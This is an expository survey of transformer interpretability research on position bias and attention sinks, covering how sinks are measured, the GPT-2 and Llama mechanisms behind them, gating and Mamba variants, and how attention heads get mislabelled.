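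*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows by counterexample that a causal mask and residual connections don't always produce a U-shape. If the value matrices are zero, attention moves no information, so the mask can't give early tokens more influence. If a network consists only of residual connections and every position's prediction counts equally, every input matters equally. The peak at the last token therefore depends partly on measuring the output there. That suits a model answering a prompt, but in ordinary training the model makes a prediction at every position.

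Contributions along different routes can also cancel. For example, suppose the residual route contributes 1, 0.5 and 1 to the beginning, middle and end, and the attention route contributes -1, 0.5 and -1. Each route alone is U-shaped in strength, but their sum is 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle has any influence. This can't happen in Chowdhury's formula, which models each layer's value and output matrices as multiplication by a single positive number.

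These extreme cases show that the mask alone doesn't determine the influence curve. They don't contradict the measurements in untrained models, where random weights make such precise cancellation unlikely. Huan and Yuan give conditions under which a U-shape must appear, but one would have to check them for each trained model.

### Influence and attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention within a head regardless of its meaning. Attention within a head is a different quantity from influence across layers. In the two-layer example without residual connections, the first token has 52% of the influence on the last token, but neither attention map contains a sink, since the last row of each is 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25. Chowdhury calls the mask the "true origin" of sinks because it concentrates influence at the start before training begins,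 but the example shows that this concentration can occur without a sink.

Adding layers doesn't change this. With a hundred layers of even attention, the first token would have nearly all the influence, but each map would still be flat across every row. A sink requires a much higher score for one token than for the others, and the mask adds zero to the score of every permitted token. The proofs about influence therefore don't explain why a trained head would put 90% of its weight on the first token.

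The mask may still affect where sinks form. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* notes that earlier experiments with a sliding window found sinks at the first token of the whole text, not the first token of each window. When all tokens could attend to a prefix of several tokens, sinks formed on every token of the prefix. Influence accumulates in the same places. These results are consistent with the mask making some tokens convenient sinks, but they don't show what makes training create a sink.

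Evidence from trained models also suggests that the mask is not the sole cause of position bias. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, moved the special start token of Llama-3.2-1B from the first position to the ninth. The strongest attention to the ninth position then reached 0.92, although the first position still received 0.59. When they put a random uncommon token first instead, the first position received less than 0.05. The mask was the same each time, so the token's identity must matter.

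An untrained network can even favour opposite ends of the text in its influence and its attention scores. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, studied the effect of LayerNorm, a step that rescales each vector to a standard length before attention. Suppose the first layer averages evenly over unrelated input vectors. The outputs at positions $i$ and $j$, with $j$ earlier, then share $j$ inputs, and their dot product is proportional to

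$$\frac{j}{i\,j} = \frac{1}{i}$$

which is the same for every $j$. But an average of many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average of few. Once LayerNorm has made all the vectors equally long, the dot product is proportional to $\sqrt{j/i}$ instead, and later tokens score higher. For a query at position 100, the value is 0.995 at position 99 and 0.5 at position 25.

The full calculation, in which each token attends mostly to itself in the first layer, gives a much weaker effect. In simulations with ten tokens and 64-entry vectors, the nearer of two earlier tokens had the higher second-layer score 50.0% of the time when the inputs were unrelated. This rose to 55.4% when the inputs shared a common component, as token vectors in trained models usually do, and was 54.6% when residual connections were also added.

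Kim and colleagues used no query or key matrices, so similar vectors automatically had high scores. With random matrices, the preference for recent tokens would mostly develop during training, as it did in the hybrid models of Dawes and colleagues.

### Position in the softmax denominator

The mask also lets absolute position into the attention weights of a single head, even when the scores depend only on distance. If $f(d)$ is the score at distance $d$, the weight is

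$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i-1} e^{f(d)}}$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with every new token. If a head gives the previous token a score of 2 and every other token 0, the previous token's weight is 0.88 at position 2, 0.45 at position 10 and 0.07 at position 100. An attention map would show a diagonal line that fades along the text, although the head follows the same rule throughout. The uniform causal prior is the special case in which $f$ is zero everywhere.

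How long the leak lasts depends on the attention scores. Under an ALiBi penalty with a slope of 1/2, distant tokens add almost nothing to the softmax denominator, so the denominator is nearly constant after a few tokens. The leak lasts much longer in a head with flatter scores.

To measure the leak in trained RoPE models, Ruscio and colleagues gave each distance its own free parameter, then checked how much more of the variation absolute positions could explain. On 256-token Wikipedia texts, absolute positions explained an additional 1.2 to 1.8% on average. The figure was 25 to 31% for queries at the first five positions and 6.5 to 8% for the next seven. The larger effect at early positions fits the formula, because adding one term changes a short sum far more than a long one. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average was about the same on random tokens as on real text.

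They then removed the mask without retraining and attributed the part of the effect that disappeared to the denominator. By this measure, the mask accounts for 82% of the leak in Llama-3.2-1B and 64% in the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The exact shares are doubtful, because the paper's layer-by-layer results imply 38% rather than 64% for the 3-billion model, and 34% for Mistral-7B, where the overall figures imply 88%. Removing the mask also runs the model under conditions absent from its training and changes the vectors that later layers receive.

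The rest of the leak comes from position information in those vectors. The first token attends only to itself, so if every text begins with the same start token, the vector at that position is the same in every text at every layer. Later tokens that attend to it receive a constant signal marking the start. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama with the mask removed, replacing the start token's input vector with that of a random token reduced the remaining leak at the first five positions by 40%. The researchers didn't isolate the sources of the other 60%.

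## Attention sinks: why the first token draws attention

In most trained language models, the brightest part of an attention map is a vertical stripe at the left edge. Many tokens give much of their attention to the first token, even if it is only a start marker or the word "The". As the earlier sections showed, neither the causal mask nor ALiBi's distance penalty explains this attention sink.

An attempt to save memory showed how much models depend on the sink. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues ran models on very long texts while storing keys and values only for a window of recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of the window, when perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping the keys and values for four initial tokens was enough to fix the problem.

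### Counting sink heads

The usual measure comes from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, the researchers average the attention weight on the first token over all $T$ rows of the map:

$$\bar a_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}$$

A head counts as a sink head if its average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3, and a model's sink score is the share of its heads that pass this threshold. The threshold is a practical choice, and the result depends on the length of the text. A head that spreads its attention evenly averages 0.07 over 64 tokens, the length the researchers use. Over eight tokens it averages 0.34, so it would pass without preferring any token.

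*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes another criterion. A token is a sink if the total of its column in the map exceeds the average column total by a large factor, such as 1,000. Every row sums to 1, so the average column total is also 1, and no token in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens can reach that factor. Under the survey's definition, a sink must also carry little information, so a character's name that many later words attend to for good reason isn't a sink, however high its total.

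The table gives sink scores for four models on ordinary text, on random tokens, and on one token repeated throughout.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the sink remains when the tokens are random, so it doesn't come from the meaning of the text. The last column shows that it does need something to distinguish the first token from the rest. Mistral and Llama use RoPE, so when a text repeats one token, attention averages identical values and every position has the same vector in every layer, including the first. GPT-2 XL adds a different position vector at each position, so its first token still differs from the rest.

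The sink develops during training. In a model with about 60 million parameters, it appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. The same model never developed one when trained for as many steps on far less data. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the share of sink heads from 18% to 41%. By the definitions used so far, the sink is a learned positional prior.

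### Where a head puts weight it has no use for

When the current token has not occurred before, an induction head has nothing to copy, but its attention weights must still sum to 1. Spreading them over the text would add an average of unrelated values to the residual stream, while putting them on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing.

In Llama 3 8B, the first token fits the role of an attention sink. From an early layer on, its vector in the residual stream is far longer than any other token's because a few entries, known as massive activations, are enormous. The normalization step before attention keeps those entries large and shrinks the rest. The resulting value vector is very short, and the key vector is too. A short key would by itself lead to low attention scores, but this key points in much the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which more than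 makes up for its length.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, work out what a near-zero value does to the head's output. If the first token is the sink, then

$$\sum_{j} a_{ij} v_j \approx (1-a_{i1}) \sum_{j>1} \tilde a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{i1}}$$

The weights $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1, and the factor $1-a_{i1}$ turns the whole output up or down. This factor depends on how well the other tokens' scores compete with the sink's:

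$$1-a_{i1} = \sigma\!\left(\ln \sum_{j>1} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i1}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the sink scores 5 and the logarithm for all other tokens comes to 2. The factor is then 0.05 and the head is nearly off. If one more token matches the query and scores 8, the logarithm rises to 8.0 and the factor to 0.95. An induction head can therefore stay on the sink for most of a text and switch on at the second "Priya". As a check on the approximation, Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to exactly zero, which hardly affected performance.

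The first token is a convenient attention sink because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens, so its vector contains no information from the rest of the text. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token attend to the whole prompt in a single layer, without retraining the model. The sink weakened, and attention shifted toward tokens with content.

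But the mask doesn't determine where the sink forms. In the 60-million-parameter experiments, putting the same token second or third in every training text moved the sink to that token. When the first two tokens were random, the sink mostly moved to the second position, where 14.1% of heads had a sink, compared with 2.0% at the first.

### A 60/40 split in a nearly idle head

Suppose a text consists of a start token and "The dog barks". At "barks", a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the start token, 0.06 to "dog", 0.04 to "The" and practically none to "barks". On the attention map, the bright first column makes the other weights hard to see. Leaving out that column and rescaling each row gives "dog" 0.60 and "The" 0.40. The head then appears to divide its attention between two words and favor the subject, although the two words together received only 0.10 of its attention.

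This head is almost idle. It outputs only a tenth of the 60/40 mixture that the redrawn map suggests. A head with weights of 0.02, 0.59 and 0.39 would produce practically the same redrawn map but, with the same value vectors, nearly ten times the output. The redrawn map also omits the head's strongest preference, which is for the start token. The start token's attention score is 2.7 points higher than that of "dog", while "dog" scores only 0.4 higher than "The".

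The redrawn map does describe what happens when the start token is removed from the cache. The softmax then divides the full weight among the remaining tokens, and the head outputs the 60/40 mixture at ten times its previous strength. If many heads do this at once, that would explain why the model breaks down.

Switching off the entire head is much less harmful, because it removes only the small output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing heads with high sink scores consistently had little effect, especially in deeper layers. This supports the idea that these heads are nearly idle, at least on that exam. It doesn't show that they never do anything, since an induction head would also look idle on text without repetition, and other heads may compensate for a removed head.

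A token that forms a bright column in an attention map can still affect the output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) argues that where attention concentrates and what the attended token does are separate questions. It cites an experiment on image-generating transformers in which editing the scores or values of sink tokens changed the image. Interpreting a sink therefore requires checking the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight.

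### How GPT-2 produces its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to particular parameters in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Like Qwen, GPT-2 adds learned biases to its queries and keys. Multiplying out the score gives

$$\sqrt{d_h}\, s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

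The terms containing $b_K$ are the same for every key in a row, so they do not affect the attention weights. The term $b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j)$ depends on the key's position and token but not on the query, so it raises or lowers a token's score equally for all later tokens. In layers 4 to 11, this term is far larger for the first position than for any other.

The first token draws attention because of the position vector $p_1$ that GPT-2 adds to it. The feed-forward layer in the first block transforms this vector, and the sum of the original and transformed vectors has three entries that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. These entries stay in the residual stream, and in later layers the key matrices map them to a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, so their dot product is large. The corresponding keys for other positions tend to point away from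 the bias.

This account treats the effect of $p_1$ as separate from the token it accompanies, which is only an approximation in a nonlinear network. The researchers tested this approximation by comparing the predicted vector with the change $p_1$ makes to the feed-forward layer's output. The cosine similarity was above 0.99, but it fell to a median of 0.76 when they included the first block's attention and normalization.

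They then intervened on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. The table shows the average attention the first position received from tokens in the second half of each text. If attention were spread evenly, the first position would receive 0.034.

| Intervention | Weight on the first position | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
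| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3% |
| Swap the transformed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Swap the raw position signals in the same place | 0.557 | 99% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 | 100% |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 | 50% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 18% |
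| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the large entries | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 | 100% |

The sink in GPT-2 depends on the position and not on the token. Erasing the token's embedding changes nothing, while replacing its position vector removes the sink entirely. (In Llama, as the experiments with a displaced start token showed, the token matters too.)

Both swaps act on the output of the first feed-forward layer. According to the paper, swapping the transformed signals moves the sink to the second position. Swapping the raw signals shows that later layers use the feed-forward layer's transformation of $p_1$, not $p_1$ itself. This doesn't show that position vectors are unimportant, because the transformed signal is computed from $p_1$.

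The query bias and the three columns account for only part of the sink. Without the bias, the first position still gets seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the network must contribute. The result of skipping every feed-forward layer is the hardest to interpret, because doing so damages much more than the sink.

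The researchers conclude more broadly that no single mechanism produces sinks in all architectures. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias. Others have sinks without any position encoding, and an earlier study found them even in transformers without feed-forward layers. Each part of the GPT-2 circuit is therefore unnecessary in some other model. The researchers take this as a sign that training produces sinks from whatever parts are available, and they warn that a fix designed for one architecture may have no effect in another.

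The argument establishes that other models can't all use GPT-2's exact parameters. At a coarser level, GPT-2 and Llama 3 look rather similar, since in both an unusual first key aligns with something that most queries share. In a footnote, Ran-Milo and colleagues allow that a model without a query bias could get the same effect from a constant entry in the token vectors. They don't claim to explain why a model benefits from a sink.

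### A by-product of the softmax or a brake on mixing

The attention sink may be a by-product of the softmax. The best evidence for this comes from retraining the 60-million-parameter model with one part changed at a time. The table shows the share of heads with a sink on the first token.

| Design | Sink heads |
|---|---|
| RoPE with softmax (the default) | 18.2% |
| No position encoding | 20.4% |
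| ALiBi | 20.8% |
| Learned position vectors | 33.1% |
| Extra learned key with a value of zero | 0.0% |
| Learned constant added to the head's output | 17.5% |
| Sigmoid weights that need not sum to 1 | 0.4% |
| Sigmoid weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% |

The sink forms with any position encoding, and also without one. Of two sigmoid attention designs that differ only in whether the weights must sum to 1, only the one with that constraint produces a sink. In a one-billion-parameter model, sigmoid weights without the constraint cut the share of sink heads from 45.1% to 2.5%, with a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07).

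A sink evidently has to be a place where attention has little effect, and models learn to use the first token as one. When every head had an extra learned key with no value attached, 73.3% of heads had a sink on that key and none had one on the first token. The researchers then gave the key a fixed value vector and increased the vector's length. At a length of 20, only 1.5% of heads still had a sink on the key, while 25.9% had one on the first token.

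Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they keep the model from over-mixing. Each attention step averages token vectors, and after many steps the vectors can become too similar to tell apart, as in the four-token example in the previous section. A head that attends to the sink avoids this averaging. According to *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, this matters most in deep models that process long texts.

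The over-mixing account is compatible with the by-product account. The softmax explains why an idle head must still put its weight somewhere, and over-mixing explains why idling is useful. The sigmoid experiment can't distinguish between them, because a sigmoid head can idle without a sink by giving every token a tiny weight. In both accounts, part of the cause is built into the architecture (the constraint on the weights and the averaging) and part is learned in training (the first token's unusual key and short value).

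Some indirect evidence links sinks to good performance. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) trained models with different head sizes and found that sinks grew steadily stronger as head size increased from 8 to 128 dimensions. The paper's explanation is that a larger head has more dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from the others. When the total size of all heads stayed the same, fewer and larger heads gave both stronger sinks and better perplexity. But larger heads could improve prediction for other reasons, so this doesn't show that the sinks helped.

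### The sink as a reference frame

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, deny that the sink is an artifact of the architecture. In their view, a model needs fixed reference points to keep the directions of its token vectors comparable, much as a map needs an origin, and sink tokens provide them. They distinguish three arrangements:

- In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the start token serves as a single origin and typically gets 30 to 40% of the attention.
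- In Qwen2.5 and Phi-2, several tokens each get 10 to 15%.
- In encoders such as BERT, attention gathers at the markers at both ends of the text.

One study analysed the attention maps of about 15 models as networks of connected tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, it found 120 heads that specialized in a single token, always the start token. Llama's networks were star-shaped, with one token at the hub. Qwen2.5-7B had only seven such specialized heads, mostly focused on commas. Pythia checkpoints showed organized attention very early in training, well before performance levelled off.

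These measurements describe how sinks differ between models, but they don't show that sinks work as coordinate systems. Any attention map with a single column of high weights becomes a star when drawn as a network, whatever the column's function. The test sentences were also short, between 6 and 50 tokens. In a six-token sentence, a causal head with perfectly even attention already gives the first token an average weight of 0.41.

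A more serious problem is the paper's claim that the first token becomes the origin because RoPE leaves it unrotated and so gives it a computational advantage. A RoPE score depends only on the distance between two tokens. If a model numbered its positions from 100 instead of 0, the first token would be rotated like all the others, and every score would stay the same. Sinks also form without RoPE, as the retraining experiments showed. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) points instead to tokens that concentrate their attention on themselves, which keeps their values from mixing with those of other tokens.

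The near-zero value is also a problem for this account. If later tokens used the sink's content as a reference point, erasing its value should do damage, but Fu and colleagues found that it does hardly any. The sink could still organize the queries and keys. In ordinary models, they found that queries cluster around the sink's key while the other keys lie apart from it. They regard this as a handicap because it leaves less room for telling ordinary tokens apart. The pattern disappears in models designed to work without a sink, so a transformer evidently doesn't need it.

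There is less disagreement about the origin of the sink than the word "artifact" suggests. Ruscio and colleagues also regard the sink as learned, since they say that reference frames form during training, within limits set by the architecture. They differ over what the sink is for.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* mentions another possible explanation, that models store information in sinks and retrieve it later. A sink on the first token can't store information about the rest of the text, because the causal mask prevents that token from attending to later ones. Sinks on later tokens, such as commas and full stops, could store information about the text before them.

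### Giving heads another way to idle

If sinks exist because heads need a way to do nothing, they should disappear once heads have a better one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models provide a test. Each head has a learned number $c$ that takes part in the softmax without belonging to any token:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c} + \sum_{l\le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than 1. In the earlier example, $c$ could absorb the 0.90, leaving 0.06 for "dog" and 0.04 for "The". Fu and colleagues report that the first token in gpt-oss no longer has an unusual key or a bright column.

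The company MiniMax had less success. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, added the same kind of number to a 10-billion-parameter pilot model in which each token attends only to selected blocks of text. In some heads the learned number absorbed most of the spare attention, but in several others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity didn't consistently improve, and the company left the feature out of its final design. The team also initially forced the model to include the first block of text in every selection. When they dropped this rule, the model kept selecting that block.

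One possible reason for the mixed result is that $c$ is the same for every query. The first token's key can score high with some queries and low with others, which gives a head finer control over when it idles. The extra key in the 60-million-parameter model had the same flexibility, and it replaced the first token completely. But the two models differ in so many other ways that this explanation is only a guess.

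Gated attention is a cleaner test because it leaves the softmax alone. In Qwen3-Next, each head multiplies its output by a gate between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token's vector:

$$o_i = g_i\, W_O \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad g_i = \sigma(w\cdot x_i)$$

When a head has a gate that can reduce its output, the sink disappears, even though the attention weights still have to sum to 1. The sum-to-1 rule therefore can't be the whole cause. A sink forms when the weights must sum to 1 and the head has no other way to reduce its output. This supports the view that the sink acts as an off switch. It also fits the over-mixing account, since a closed gate prevents mixing too.

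Gating makes attention maps look cleaner but doesn't necessarily make them more informative. Fu and colleagues measured how active each head was on average, using $1-a_{i1}$ for Llama-3.1-8B and the corresponding quantities for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next. In all three models, some heads were consistently active while many others contributed very little. A gated head can show a 60/40 split on its raw attention map while its gate is only 0.1. In an ordinary model, the bright first column would show that the head was contributing little.

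Some of this idling may be wasteful. Fu and colleagues trained models of up to 2 billion parameters with a penalty for uneven use of heads, and performance improved whether the models used ordinary attention, learned sinks or gates. This result is compatible with the over-mixing account, because the penalty only evens out activity across the heads of a layer and still lets them all idle when that helps.

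### First-token attraction in Mamba

Mamba, a family of models that compress earlier text into a running state, has no softmax attention at all. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, nevertheless report an attention sink there. A Mamba layer's output can be rewritten as a weighted sum of earlier tokens, and in simplified form the weight of token $j$ for token $i$ is

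$$A_{ij} = (x_i^{\top} S\, x_j)\;\Delta(x_j)\;\exp\!\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta(x_k)\Big)$$

The matrix $S$ determines how well two tokens match, and $\Delta$ is a positive step size that depends on the token. The exponential shrinks with every token between the two, so it pushes the first token's weight toward zero, much as ALiBi's penalty does. The weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1.

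The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions about these parameters, the vectors of nearly all texts converge with depth, so that every later token ends up pointing in the same direction as the first token or in exactly the opposite one. The researchers computed sink scores for 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer of Falcon-Mamba-7B, with the usual threshold of 0.3. The first token's score rose with depth and dominated the last layers.

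If this is the same phenomenon, a sink doesn't require a sum-to-1 rule, but there are reasons to doubt that it is. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite an earlier study of Mamba as evidence that some architectures have little or no sink. The theorem also describes tokens becoming more alike as they pass through the layers, which is close to the over-mixing that sinks in transformers are supposed to prevent. Finally, a high sink score shows only that the first token has a large weight, while a sink in a transformer is recognized by a large weight together with a value near zero.

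Mamba's version of the sink may also depend less on training. In simulations with random parameters, later tokens gathered around the direction of the first. Measuring sink scores in an untrained Falcon-Mamba would show whether the attraction in the real model is also present before training.

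## Positional shapes shared by many heads, and the labels heads are given

Apart from the sink, the attention in a trained model falls into a few recurring shapes. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the non-sink attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the position of the attended token. Nearly half of the heads mostly attended to content at least 65 tokens back, and most of the rest attended locally. Because there are so few shapes, heads that do different work will often have similar attention maps. ALiBi guarantees this similarity by repeating the same slopes in every layer, while GPT-2's heads came to share shapes through training.

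### Positional kernels in GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector, so a first-layer attention score splits roughly into a part from the position and a part from the token. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, uses this split to calculate a head's positional prior, as a curve called the positional kernel. For a query at position $n$,

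$$\kappa_i = \frac{e^{q_n\cdot P_i/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{l\le n} e^{q_n\cdot P_l/\sqrt{d_h}}}$$

where $P_i$ is the position part of the key at $i$. To get the attention weights, one multiplies the kernel by a factor for each token and rescales:

$$a_{ni} \approx \frac{\kappa_i\, c(t_i)}{\sum_{l\le n}\kappa_l\, c(t_l)}, \qquad c(t) = e^{q_n\cdot E_t/\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $E_t$ is the token part of its key. The split isn't exact, because LayerNorm rescales the sum of the two vectors, whose length depends on both. Gibson approximates the length, which works because the two kinds of vector are nearly perpendicular and the position vectors change length slowly along the text. In the six heads Gibson analyzed, the approximation typically puts 5% of the attention in the wrong place.

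The kernels come in three types. Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 (heads 3, 4 and 7 in layer 0, the first layer) have a local kernel that covers mainly the last five tokens. Seven heads have a kernel that decays slowly, and heads 0.5 and 0.11 spread their attention almost evenly. The current token changes these kernels only slightly. Estimates for later layers show the same three types, with many local kernels in the third and fourth layers.

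### Six heads that count recent words

Six of the slowly decaying heads (0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10) all decay over about 50 tokens, but they weight tokens differently. Head 0.6 gives extra attention to key words, head 0.8 favours stop words such as "the", and head 0.9 treats most tokens alike. Each head also has its own value and output matrices, so even where their attention maps match, they pass on different information.

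What makes these heads easy to analyze is that the denominator in the formula for $a_{ni}$ hardly changes. If the tokens were drawn independently, its variance would be about

$$\mathrm{Var}(c)\,\sum_i \kappa_i^2$$

If the token factors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator varies by about 5% for a kernel that falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens, and by 22% for one spread evenly over five tokens. These figures assume that tokens are independent, which real tokens aren't. Computer code and prose also have different denominators, but for ordinary prose Gibson treats the denominator as a constant and measures it once on a single "calibration text".

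The six heads then add up to something very simple. Their combined contribution to a neuron $j$ in the next feed-forward layer is roughly

$$\sum_i \kappa_i\, g_j(t_i)$$

where $g_j(t)$ is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. This is a count of recent words in which newer words weigh more and word order otherwise makes almost no difference. For neuron 704, "colour", "London" and "£" have positive numbers, while "color" and "Texas" have negative ones, so the neuron responds to Commonwealth as opposed to American English. It never fired on the calibration text. Gibson found it, along with neurons for astronomy, religious texts and code, by calculating $g_j$ from the model's weights.

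The usual method of labelling a neuron, by the passages that activate it most strongly, would have mislabelled neuron 704. Those passages are mainly price lists full of "£" signs, so some automated methods label it a currency neuron.

To check the approximation, Gibson replaced the current token with "the" at every position and compared the predicted contributions with the true ones on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 would leave only 10% unexplained after the best rescaling, so some of the error is systematic. For instance, the method consistently underestimates the contribution on the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of stop words. The approximation is good enough to find out what a neuron responds to, but less reliable for predicting its exact activation.

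All this applies to the first layer of a model that adds position vectors. In a RoPE model, a head could attend more to one word than to another at even distances and do the reverse at odd distances. Gibson looked briefly at the Pythia models and couldn't rule out that something like this happens.

### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

Averaging GPT-2's position vectors in groups of ten gives ten neighbouring positions the same vector, yet the model's output is almost unchanged and heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 still pick out the previous token. GPT-2 therefore mostly doesn't build previous-token heads in the obvious way, by matching the current position vector with the one before it.

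The finer positional information comes from earlier heads, which add positional signals to the residual stream, as they do in models without position encoding. Running the model on one token repeated 1,024 times isolates these signals. Averaging them in groups of ten just before head 2.2 destroys that head's attention pattern.

Head 2.2 gives higher scores to later tokens, which by itself would favour the current token, but it also gives low scores to any copy of the current token, including the token itself. Suppose the score drops by 1 for each step back and by 3 for a copy of the current token. In a long text, the previous token then gets 58% of the attention, the token before it 21%, and the current token 8%. If the previous token is the same word as the current one, its share falls to 6%. Real heads of this type also have trouble with doubled words, so a pattern that looks purely positional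 depends partly on matching tokens.

Head 4.11 is much sharper, with a true peak one token back, and relies on the output of the earlier, messier heads. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers also disrupts 4.11. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) compared the matrices and found that, for each of three induction heads, 4.11 was the earlier head whose output best fitted the induction head's queries and keys.

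In 69 of GPT-2's 144 heads, the strongest diagonal is the one a single token back. Under a loose definition, all 69 are previous-token heads, so the label covers heads that only slightly favor the previous token as well as head 4.11, which attends to almost nothing else.

### What "duplicate-token head" covers

If a text mentions Mary and John and then continues "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the circuit that makes this prediction. It named two heads, 0.1 and 3.0, duplicate-token heads because they attend from the second "John" to the first. It called head 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it also attends to the words in between.

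As a check, they ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy, while 0.10 didn't stand out. But every copy is exactly 100 tokens back, so the test can't show how a head's attention changes with distance. The researchers also say they didn't have time to check whether the query and key matrices detect matching tokens.

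Heads that share this label can have different kernels. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 have slowly decaying kernels, so they attend mostly to nearby repeats. Head 0.5 also attends to repeats, but its kernel is nearly uniform. This suggests that 0.1 and 0.10 serve grammatical tasks within a sentence or two, and that 0.5 finds distant repeats for later heads such as induction heads. That is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require removing each head and testing repeats at different distances. Head 0.10 is also one of the six word-counting heads, because it spreads its attention when there is nothing to match.

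In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) gave GPT-2 sentences with and without repeated words and at first grouped head 3.0 with 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 as heads that test whether a token has appeared before. In a control with a fixed length of 200 tokens, when a token had no earlier copy, 0.1 and 0.5 falsely responded to the earlier text at most 4% of the time, but 3.0 responded every time. Balogh then concluded that 3.0 simply attends to whatever came before.

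That conclusion may go too far. The control counts attention to the earlier text only when it exceeds 0.1, so a head that attends to the first token when it has nothing to match would also fail. On the original sentences, head 3.0 gave a repeated word 51 times its baseline attention. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) still lists heads 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0 together as duplicate-token heads.

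### The fixed-offset control

Early studies of BERT already had a good way to avoid mistaking position for grammar. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated the word that each word attended to most as the head's prediction of a grammatical link, then compared the best of the 144 heads with the best rule of the form "always choose the word $k$ places away". The table gives the accuracy of each on newspaper text.

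| Link | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Particle to its verb ("give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Article to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Adjective to its noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies ("stock market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All links | 34.5% | 26.3% |

A rule that always picks the preceding word does nearly as well as the particle head, which without the last column would seem to be the best head in the model at identifying grammatical relations. The noun head has no real advantage over a fixed offset, particularly since it is the best of 144 heads. The object head is more than twice as accurate as any fixed offset, so distance alone can't explain its accuracy.

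Beating every fixed offset doesn't show that a head tracks grammatical structure, because a head that attends to the nearest verb could do the same. For links between mentions of the same person or thing, the same paper compared heads with tougher rules. The nearest mention was correct 27% of the time, the nearest mention with the same main word 52%, and the best head's choice 65%.

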